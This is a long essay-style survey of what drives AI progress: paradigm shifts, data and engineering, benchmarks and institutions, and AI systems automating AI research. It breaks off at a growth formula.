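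The psychologist Walter Schneider applied the theory to neural networks in 1987, when he asked whether connectionism, the study of mind through networks of simple units, was a paradigm shift for psychology. AI researchers now use "paradigm" more loosely. In his Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls reasoning a paradigm and says nobody knows what will follow it.

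The scaling years fit Kuhn's description of normal science well, because the scaling law gave every laboratory the same puzzle and a way to measure success. The return of neural networks after 2012 looks like one of his paradigm shifts. Within a few years, much of what researchers knew about designing visual features by hand had lost its value.

The core methods were old. Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter affects the error, became popular in 1986. This doesn't rule out a revolution in Kuhn's sense, which is a change in what a community accepts and can rest on an old idea. Kuhn noted that Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, when astronomers had no pressing reason to listen.

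Kuhn also thought that rival paradigms lack a common standard, so evidence alone can't settle the choice between them. This part of his theory fits AlexNet less well, because AlexNet beat rival methods in an established contest, by its usual measure, and most researchers using those methods soon switched to neural networks. The Transformer and o1 fit the theory even less well. Both kept neural networks and training by gradual adjustment, so by Kuhn's standard they were very good solutions to puzzles within an existing paradigm.

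### Would another idea have served as well?

If the methods behind the bursts were old, perhaps no particular idea was essential. Jack Morris, an AI researcher, argues this in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. Without AlexNet, he suggests, another network would have performed well on the same images. Without the Transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or for state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it roughly matched BERT, an early Transformer from Google, on the same data. Morris concludes that new sources of data matter more than new methods.

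Defenders of this view can reply that the hard part is seeing what an old method could do. Lambert distinguishes small improvements to a model from the kind of idea that led to training GPT-3 or scaling up reinforcement learning into o1. This is a fair point, but it greatly widens the meaning of "concept". If deciding to train a very large model counts as a new concept, the view includes much of the compute view and is harder to prove wrong.

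The state-space result is also weaker than it looks, because BERT was small. Suppose two designs tie in a small experiment, but the avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.05) for one and C^(−0.04) for the other, where C is compute as a multiple of that experiment's compute. To match the better design at compute C, the weaker one needs C^(0.05/0.04) = C^1.25. At 10,000 times the original scale, it needs 10 times as much compute as the better one, and at 100 million times, it needs 100 times as much. These exponents are invented, but the Transformer's measured advantage over older designs does grow with scale. A fair test would train both designs at several sizes, with the same data and equal tuning effort.

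Even that test would show only that a substitute exists. Measuring how much an idea sped up progress also requires knowing how long the field would have waited for the substitute. The BERT case can't show this, because the team that matched BERT already knew what it had to match. Independent discoveries are better evidence of the delay. Morris believes that researchers at Google and DeepMind developed speculative decoding, a way to make models answer faster, at about the same time, which suggests that losing either team would have slowed the field little. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months, but its developers knew that OpenAI had succeeded, which made their work much easier. Nobody has compiled enough cases to estimate a typical delay for major ideas.

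### What the results of 2026 say about limits

In spring 2025, many people thought existing methods were reaching their limits. Morris noted that two very large new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, were only marginally better than their predecessors, and that language models had scored 5% on a recent mathematics olympiad exam. Lambert thought pretraining was saturating and research might even be slowing down. He expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration.

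He was wrong about the acceleration, as the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 shows. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof took 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Whatever limit people saw in 2025 did not apply to what language models could do in mathematics.

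These results are weaker evidence against the claim that progress needs new concepts, because the laboratories have not published their methods. A loss curve that steepens so sharply suggests that OpenAI changed something important. If the change was a new idea, 2026 fits Sutskever's description of an age of research, but he underestimated the existing approach if the change came from better data and many small refinements.

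Mathematics is also the subject in which reasoning training should work best, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. LeCun's complaint is about video and physical action, so a proof about prime numbers doesn't address it. Hassabis had said in January that solving a problem someone has already posed falls far short of true invention, such as a new theory of physics, and Bernhard Riemann had already posed this problem. The claim about learning efficiency also needs a different test. Sutskever points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone grading each attempt. If a model built with known methods could learn an unfamiliar skill that quickly, it would be strong evidence that he and Chollet were wrong about what is missing.

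## The view that data and engineering drive progress

Jack Morris doubts that any one idea was essential, and in the essay that Freethink reprinted, he also argues that each big advance in language models was the first large-scale use of a new source of data. People who share this view give most of the credit to collecting, cleaning and creating training data. A related view is that most of the credit belongs to the engineering that makes very large training runs succeed.

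### Four leaps and four sources of data

Morris matches each breakthrough with the source it opened:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep networks such as AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with category labels |
| Transformer language models (2017–18) | The text of the web |
| Chatbots that learn from human feedback (2022) | People's judgements of which answers are good |
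| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers |

After each breakthrough, researchers rushed to collect the rest of the new data source and to get more out of it. If so, progress would come in bursts, because new sources are rare. Morris also thinks any dataset limits what a model can learn from it, whatever the model's design. His evidence is that the state-space model matched BERT when trained on the same text.

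New data sources alone don't easily explain the timing of advances. ImageNet came out in 2009, and every entrant in the 2010 and 2011 contests had it, but errors fell sharply only with AlexNet in 2012. The web also existed long before the Transformer. Progress from a new data source seems to require a method that can use it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) explains in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* why older methods couldn't use the web well. In a recurrent network, the training signal fades as it passes back through a long text, so the network can't learn links between distant words even with ample compute. But in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), he suggests that the Transformer is only the first of a class of suitable designs. If he is right, another such design could have replaced the Transformer, as Morris supposes, but LSTMs probably couldn't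 have.

### Algorithmic progress as data progress

Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025), Millidge argued that much of this remainder came from better data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations, and to that of a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam.

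A model learns common patterns before rare ones, so on raw web text it picks up forum slang and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics. To use invented numbers, suppose one token in a thousand is mathematics. A run on 10 trillion tokens then contains 10 billion tokens of it. If the developer raises the share to 30%, the model sees the same 10 billion after about 33 billion tokens, or 300 times sooner. Only a developer who has that much good mathematics can get this speedup. The model would also be worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so this kind of progress improves exam scores but may not improve loss at all.

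Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new recipes on both old and new data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a small experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. In that experiment, better data accounted for more of the improvement than better recipes did.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He did not measure the sources of this roughly 600-fold saving, but he guesses that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning algorithms by 5, and tuning to the hardware by 2.5. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected set of educational pages.

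### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

The web supplied text for pretraining, but developers have to build most of the tasks for reinforcement learning. They build them in environments, which are programs where a model can act and receive a score. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) report that a copy of a commercial website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

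They also describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, was built. Its makers started with about 450,000 proposed changes to programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote installation instructions for each program, and software then ran the tests with and without the fix. The makers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the initial changes. DeepSeek used a similar number of GitHub tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

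Tasks in law or medicine need experts to write and grade them. Laboratories pay lawyers as much as $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which recruits such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

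These sums are large, but small next to what the leading laboratories spend on computing. Spending is a poor guide to importance, though, since even a cheap input can be essential. Money spent on data can also be wasted, and 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, test what happens when they leave it out, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

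Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument for the importance of data in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy much of a leader's data by training on the answers its model gives to the public, but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. If the tricks mattered most, he reasons, catching up would be harder. But rivals also invent tricks of their own. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post in the same debate, lists many used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that a well-known estimate of algorithmic progress didn't test. One is an optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters, that let Kimi K2 train on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss.

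### Do synthetic data count as data?

Critics object that better data often come from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned without any human games. It trained on games it played against itself, which got better as the program improved. Those games wouldn't exist without the algorithm, so it seems odd to credit data for the program's strength. Critics make the same argument about reasoning models, since checkable mathematics problems were of little use for training until someone worked out how to learn from them.

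Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data, since the model learns to predict its own successful attempts. Millidge replies that the algorithm worked in the first place because better pretraining data had produced models that sometimes succeeded.

I think the critics are right about Go but less right about most other work. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the winner of every game without human grading, so the algorithm accounted for nearly all the progress. No such rules exist for preparing a merger or repairing a large program, so someone has to write the tasks and a way to grade them.

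When a gain needs both the tasks and the algorithm, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Epoch AI avoids dividing it by using a broader term, "software progress". In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

### A rerun of a network from 1989

A small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows how much the division can depend on labels. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original learned from 7,291 small images over three days, and Karpathy's laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds. He had to reconstruct the lost dataset from a later one. He then added modern methods one after another, and finally more data:

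| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern loss function and optimiser | 72 |
| Training images also shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units in training) and a newer activation function | 32 |
| About seven times as many training images | 24 |

Modern methods cut the error rate from about 4% to 1.6%, and adding more data then cut it to about 1.2%. On a log scale, methods account for 77% of the improvement and data for 23%. But when Karpathy trained the old network on the extra images without the new methods, its mistakes fell from 82 to 54, so adding the data first raises its share to 34%.

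The largest single step, shifting images by a pixel, is also the hardest to classify. It produces new training examples from old ones, so it is a simple form of synthetic data. Counting it as data would raise data's share in the table from 23% to 65%.

The result is weak evidence about the relative value of data today. A difference of eight mistakes could be partly luck, and a sevenfold increase in data is tiny compared with the growth since 1989. By Karpathy's rough estimate, modern image collections hold 100 million times as much pixel data as the 1989 set. He also found that he was running out of easy improvements and would need a larger network. Many well-known later inventions wouldn't have helped him, because they matter only in much larger models.

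### Engineering as the removal of obstacles

Those inventions are central to Millidge's account of engineering. He calls scaling a "regime" that developers enter only after they have removed everything that would stop a larger model from improving. They need a suitable training objective, rich enough data, a stable architecture, a good optimiser and reliable infrastructure. He thinks the field took so long to discover scaling because anyone who simply enlarged an early network was likely to fail.

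Unstable gradients were one obstacle to training deep networks. The gradient is the signal used to adjust each parameter, and in a plain network every layer multiplies it by some factor as it passes backward. Over a hundred layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. Residual connections, which became standard after 2015, add each layer's output to a running total, so the signal has a path that avoids the repeated multiplication.

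Memory speed was also a bottleneck. To write each new token, a Transformer has to read the stored keys and values for all the earlier tokens, and chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data from memory. Letting several queries share the same keys and values reduced the reading, and Millidge credits this and similar changes with increasing the length of text a model can use from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and this design let the largest models grow from hundreds of billions of parameters to about 10 trillion.

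Some obstacles are programming bugs. If one leaks a little information about the next token into the input, a small model may be unable to use it and will train normally, but a large model learns to use it and the run collapses. Hardware also fails more often as clusters grow. If each chip lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes, so the software has to save its progress and recover quickly. Millidge says infrastructure is now often the hardest part in practice.

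### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention, a widely used program for calculating attention, shows what removing an obstacle involves. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each part of the network that calculates attention produces a grid of about a million weights. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) saw in *FlashAttention* that moving these weights to and from memory took longer than calculating them. Nvidia's A100 chip has a large main memory and, beside each processor, a tiny one that is about ten times faster. Standard programs wrote the full grid of scores to the main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights out and read them again.

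The difficulty in avoiding this is that each weight is exp(score) divided by a sum over all the tokens, so a program seems to need every score before it can finish any weight. FlashAttention gets around this as follows:

1. It loads one block of queries, keys and values into the fast store and calculates their scores.
2. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, the running sum ℓ of exp(score − m), and the output so far.
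3. When a later block contains a larger score, it multiplies the old sum by exp(m_old − m_new), rescales the output to match, and adds the new terms.
4. After the last block it has the exact answer, without ever having stored the full grid.

Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 3. Then the running maximum is m = 3, and the running sum is ℓ = exp(−2) + 1 = 1.135. The next block has scores of 5 and 2, so m becomes 5. The old sum shrinks to 1.135 × exp(−2) = 0.154, the new terms add 1 + exp(−3) = 1.050, and ℓ becomes about 1.203, the same as if the program had processed all four scores at once. Training needs the attention weights again later, and FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them.

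In a test on a version of GPT-2, FlashAttention took 13% more arithmetic but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports a typical speed-up of two to three times. Earlier rival methods that approximated attention reduced the arithmetic but were often no faster. FlashAttention's two main techniques, working in blocks and recalculating, were already well established.

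Because training compute counts arithmetic operations, FlashAttention has a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.89 on this test, which is formally a loss. Its benefit is that the same chips perform more operations in the same time. In a similar example from Byrnes, a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% of their theoretical speed, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An outsider sees constant utilisation and a larger cluster, and credits the whole gain to compute. Engineers are therefore responsible for some of the growth that supporters of the compute view cite. Byrnes adds that utilisation can't exceed 100%, so this work can't keep multiplying efficiency on the same hardware, though each new generation of chips requires more of it.

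Karpathy gives engineers much of the credit for AlexNet too. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* he notes that LeCun would have recognised its design and training method in 1989. Since then, other people had built faster chips, bigger hard drives, software for programming graphics chips, the image search that supplied ImageNet's first labels, and the online labour market used to clean them. Karpathy calls the work on AlexNet itself the "final assembly". He could think of no single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, and could suggest only supporting the large organisations that improve shared hardware and software.

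## The view that institutions and available tools decide what advances

Few of the people Karpathy credits for AlexNet were trying to advance AI. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he calls their many small improvements to shared infrastructure the "dark matter" of progress, and he thinks hardware and software have limited deep learning for decades. Supporters of the institutional view go further and argue that the chips, programs, contests and funding available at a given time determine which ideas succeed, so a good idea can fail for decades because nobody has the means to show that it works.

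### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker gave part of this argument its best-known name. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until more than 20 years later. She mainly blames the processors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications per example, which can all happen at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but it works through them largely in order and often waits for data from memory. A graphics chip (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, which is how it draws video-game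 scenes.

In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Google's version shows that deep networks could be trained without GPUs, but GPUs mattered because they made the experiments affordable for people without a data centre.

Researchers had asked for parallel machines since the early 1980s. But a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and ordinary processors were improving so fast that a specialised one soon lost its advantage. Only video games created a large enough market for parallel chips. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to program.

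Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" favours methods that can use more computing power. Hooker argues that the type of machine also matters, since a method can be a poor match for the available chips.

In her history, Hooker probably blames hardware too much. In the 1990s LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, so the hardware of the time could handle small images. But large labelled datasets didn't exist yet, and neural networks had a poor reputation for reasons besides hardware, including a scathing 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Today, hardware may be holding back capsule networks, which are designed to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips built for ordinary networks, so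 few people can find out whether they would work well at scale.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software that creates demand for new kinds of chip. Now that neural networks are profitable, chipmakers design for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that concentrating on what existing chips do well speeds up research but makes alternatives to the Transformer, such as diffusion models for text, more expensive to pursue.

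### What had to exist before AlexNet

AlexNet's victory in 2012 is the usual case study because AlexNet's components came from people with very different aims. The table draws on Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* and historian Hansen Hsu's account in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025).

| What AlexNet needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Labelled images | Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton and then Stanford, which published ImageNet's 14 million pictures in 2009 |
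| Crowd labour | Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who cut the labelling from an estimated 18 years to two |
| Programmable graphics chips | Nvidia, which announced its CUDA programming system in 2006 |
| A network design | LeCun, whose convolutional networks dated from 1989 |
| A way to train it | Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had popularised in 1986 |
| A public contest | Li's team, which ran it every year from 2010 |
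| Fast code and a year of tuning | Alex Krizhevsky, working with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto |

Nvidia hoped scientists would use CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Downloads peaked in 2009, then fell for three years. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built the ImageNet dataset. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, won the first two ImageNet contests, with only small improvements. AlexNet, a neural network trained using CUDA, won in 2012. The right label was among its five best guesses for 85% of the images, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner. AlexNet had only one more layer than a network LeCun described in 1998, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 60,000.

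A similar convolutional network, DanNet, which a Swiss laboratory had trained on graphics chips, had already won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Hsu reports that these wins didn't change computer vision as AlexNet's did, because the datasets were smaller. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that neural networks carried so much stigma that their acceptance might have taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet. DanNet's reception supports his view, but ImageNet also supplied more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a famous contest.

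### AI winters and the common task method

Li's contest followed a format that grew out of a funding crisis. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces its history through archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. From the 1960s, DARPA gave leading AI groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The groups disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to show progress, so they competed partly by making large promises. Funders lost patience in the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when expert systems, which were programs made of hand-written if-then rules, failed to do what their sellers had promised. Researchers call these slumps AI winters.

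Funding cycles explain increases in research effort better than they explain results. In the 1980s DARPA put $1 billion into a programme to match Japan's investment in AI computers, shortly before the approach then in favour collapsed. AlexNet came from a small group working on an unfashionable method, and heavy investment followed. Google bought the group's new company for $44 million within months.

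In 1985, with little money for speech recognition, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a contest. Each team would transcribe recordings it had never seen, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. In the first round, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University narrowly lost to a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to infer the most likely words behind a series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The following year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won easily.

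This arrangement became known as the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of its modern form: a prediction problem, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a fixed scoring rule, and a public ranking. Researchers no longer needed a shared theory of intelligence to agree on which program had made fewer mistakes.

### Donoho's argument about friction

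In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that contests speed up a field most when researchers also share their data and code. When the contest, data and code are all online, a researcher can rerun the best existing entry within minutes, change something, check the score and publish the new version for others to build on. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and credits it with most of the recent acceleration in machine learning.

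Suppose it takes three months to reproduce a rival's result and one month to improve on it. Twenty successive improvements then take 80 months. If reproducing each result takes a day instead, they take about 21 months, and many more people can take part.

Donoho supports this by describing cases where one of the three practices is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, teams used the same data and were judged by the same score, but they didn't necessarily share code, so they couldn't build directly on each other's work. Medical researchers often can't share patient data. Scientists who share data and code without a contest have no common target.

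He doesn't measure how much faster fields move with all three practices, and one of his own examples fits his argument poorly. By his account, the CASP protein structure prediction contests have followed all three since 1994, but progress was gradual until DeepMind entered with new methods and far more computing power. Low friction may therefore help good ideas spread but do little to produce them.

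Donoho also thinks that deep learning was replaceable. If AlexNet and the Transformer had never appeared, he argues, the same contests and billions of dollars would have improved some other method. Earlier contests did bring large gains in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older techniques. But Koch and Peterson argue that rival methods couldn't make nearly as much use of graphics chips or large datasets. Donoho cites a more efficient design that can match AlexNet's result, but its inventors, like those of the state-space model that matched BERT, already had a result to aim for.

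### How one approach came to dominate

In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods had comparable accuracy, and researchers also valued simplicity, mathematical guarantees and the ability to learn from few examples. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed the advantage of methods that learned quickly. Later papers mostly listed only final accuracy. Koch and Peterson argue that this change favoured deep learning, whose accuracy kept improving with size, over methods with other strengths.

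Careers and money then reinforced the trend. The safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the current best-performing model. Bigger models needed data and machines that Google and Facebook had but universities lacked, and company managers preferred the predictable gains from scaling to a risky search for alternatives. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI, while the US government spent about $6 billion. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep networks are hard to understand, so experts found them harder to judge by anything except their scores.

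Koch and Peterson call the outcome a "monoculture". In their sample, the number of deep learning papers multiplied from 2013, while the number on each rival approach stayed roughly flat and so fell as a share of the field. This fits their claim that deep learning crowded out alternatives, but it would also fit if researchers had correctly abandoned weaker methods. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving some neglected methods comparable funding and years of tuning.

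### When scores hide a lack of progress

Published scores can also give a false impression of progress. Pruning removes some of a network's parameters, often those closest to zero, and then trains the rest a little more to recover the lost accuracy. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 pruning papers. A quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common combination of dataset and network appeared in only 22 papers. Three papers put the number of operations in AlexNet at 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion.

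Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks themselves. In one setting, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples, moved accuracy from 88% to 61%. Many published differences between methods were smaller than one percentage point. According to a 2020 news report carried by SPE, an engineering society, the team found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years.

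Pruning works, and some of the newer methods may well be better, but nobody could tell which because researchers had no standard test. The case therefore supports the common task method more than it discredits it.

Recommendation systems are a better example of misleading scores. The same report describes a 2019 study that reproduced seven neural systems and found that six did no better than much simpler, older methods once those were properly tuned. A ranking is only as reliable as the work put into tuning its lower-ranked methods. *Position* (2026) makes the related argument that, across machine learning, the winner often depends on the choice of test and random variation can be larger than the reported gain.

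### Why the rankings worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but points out that the field advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, his work from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why this may have worked. A model's accuracy on one set of images doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another, but the ranking of models stays much the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the ranking didn't change.

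This is good evidence that researchers weren't just learning the quirks of one test. It doesn't answer the complaint about monoculture, because all the designs in the comparison were neural networks.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Developers train them on much of the web, so outsiders don't know how much of a model's training data resembled the test. A worse model may score higher because it was trained on more such data. He suggests training every model on the same test-like data before comparing them. That requires access to the models, which companies don't always give.

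### Research in secretive companies

*From inference to prediction* (2026) notes that other researchers could, in principle, replicate the deep-learning models of 2015 to 2021. By 2023 most of the largest laboratories often kept their models and data private. Donoho called this a throwback and expected it to be temporary. He thought a worldwide open community would narrow the gap, and that training costs couldn't rise another hundredfold over the next decade. Epoch AI's estimated growth rate implies that these costs have already risen about 40-fold in three years.

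The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, despite secrecy at AI companies. If open exchange were the main cause of rapid progress, that secrecy should have slowed the field down. One explanation is that a large company can keep most of the benefits of sharing internally, because thousands of its employees use the same code, data and tests. Another is that openness always mattered less than money and computing power. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see how research inside the companies works.

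Secrecy also makes the monoculture claim harder to check. Koch and Peterson counted published papers, and their counts stop in 2018. A company that doesn't publish its experiments could now be testing many alternatives to the Transformer, or none. It is clearer that a few firms now make many of the choices that DARPA managers, contest organisers and reviewers used to share. These firms decide which experiments get thousands of chips, and as the largest customers they can influence which chips manufacturers build.

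Discoveries still spread quickly. Open models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which fits Donoho's expectation that no laboratory can keep a lead for long. However, rivals who copy a model's answers don't need its developers to share anything.

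## The view that progress feeds on itself

Some people think machine learning moves so fast mainly because progress in the field leads to more progress. Better language models attracted the money for larger ones, and pretrained models had to become fairly good before reinforcement learning could teach them to reason. Researchers also combine old ideas into new ones, better models earn money that buys more computing power, and AI systems now do some of the research on their own successors.

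### New ideas from old ones

The Transformer combined attention, which came from translation research, with residual connections. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) traces residual connections to work in computer vision. If most new ideas combine earlier ones like this, each new idea can also be used in later combinations. Since each idea can be included or left out, N ideas give 2^N possible combinations, or about a thousand for 10 ideas and a million for 20.

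In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared combining old ideas into new ones to crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. He argued that growth is limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn the many possible ideas into something usable.

Most combinations are useless, of course. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a quip credited to his fellow economist George Akerlof, that most of them are "like chicken ice cream". Jones treats the quality of each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. Suppose the chance that a combination's quality exceeds x is e^(−θx), so that very good ones are extremely rare. The best of K combinations then has a quality of about

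(ln K)/θ

Testing ten times as many combinations always raises the best quality by 2.3/θ. So if the number tested, K, grows by a constant factor each year, the best quality rises by a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. But if researchers test all the combinations of N ideas, K is 2^N and the best quality is about 0.69·N/θ, so it grows by the same percentage each year as N.

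In this model, combination makes up for the rarity of good ideas, but it doesn't make progress accelerate. N grows at a steady rate because the number of researchers does. Patent records give the model some support. An earlier model without combinations implies that the yearly number of valuable new ideas stays constant even as the number of researchers grows, while Jones's model implies that it rises. The numbers of patents and academic papers have risen substantially, though patent counts also depend on law and business strategy.

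Growth would speed up if something could test combinations faster than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) mentions AI tools that look for new materials among combinations of molecules that people would struggle to find. But he also stresses that the research tasks AI can't do may hold back the rest.

### Money for more compute

OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the figures Ho and Whitfill use.

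Whether the loop from better models to more compute can sustain itself depends on how much revenue extra compute brings in. Suppose that doubling a company's compute raises its revenue by only 74%, and the company always spends the same share of revenue on compute. After one doubling, its compute grows 1.74-fold in the next round, then 1.56-fold, then 1.43-fold. This growth fades unless better algorithms, new uses or new investors add to it. We can't tell from OpenAI's spending whether this is happening, because the spending includes money from investors betting on future models.

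The hardware loop is also slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put improved AI systems to work on the next improvement almost immediately.

### AI systems that do AI research

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which AI systems accelerate progress by improving AI software while the hardware stays the same.

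AI systems already do some of the work of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

They also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

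A workforce of that size would probably speed up research at first, but the speedup might not last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains why with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, which the AI writes in two months. The same chips can then run two copies of the AI. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows.

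### The growth model

Economists describe this race with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

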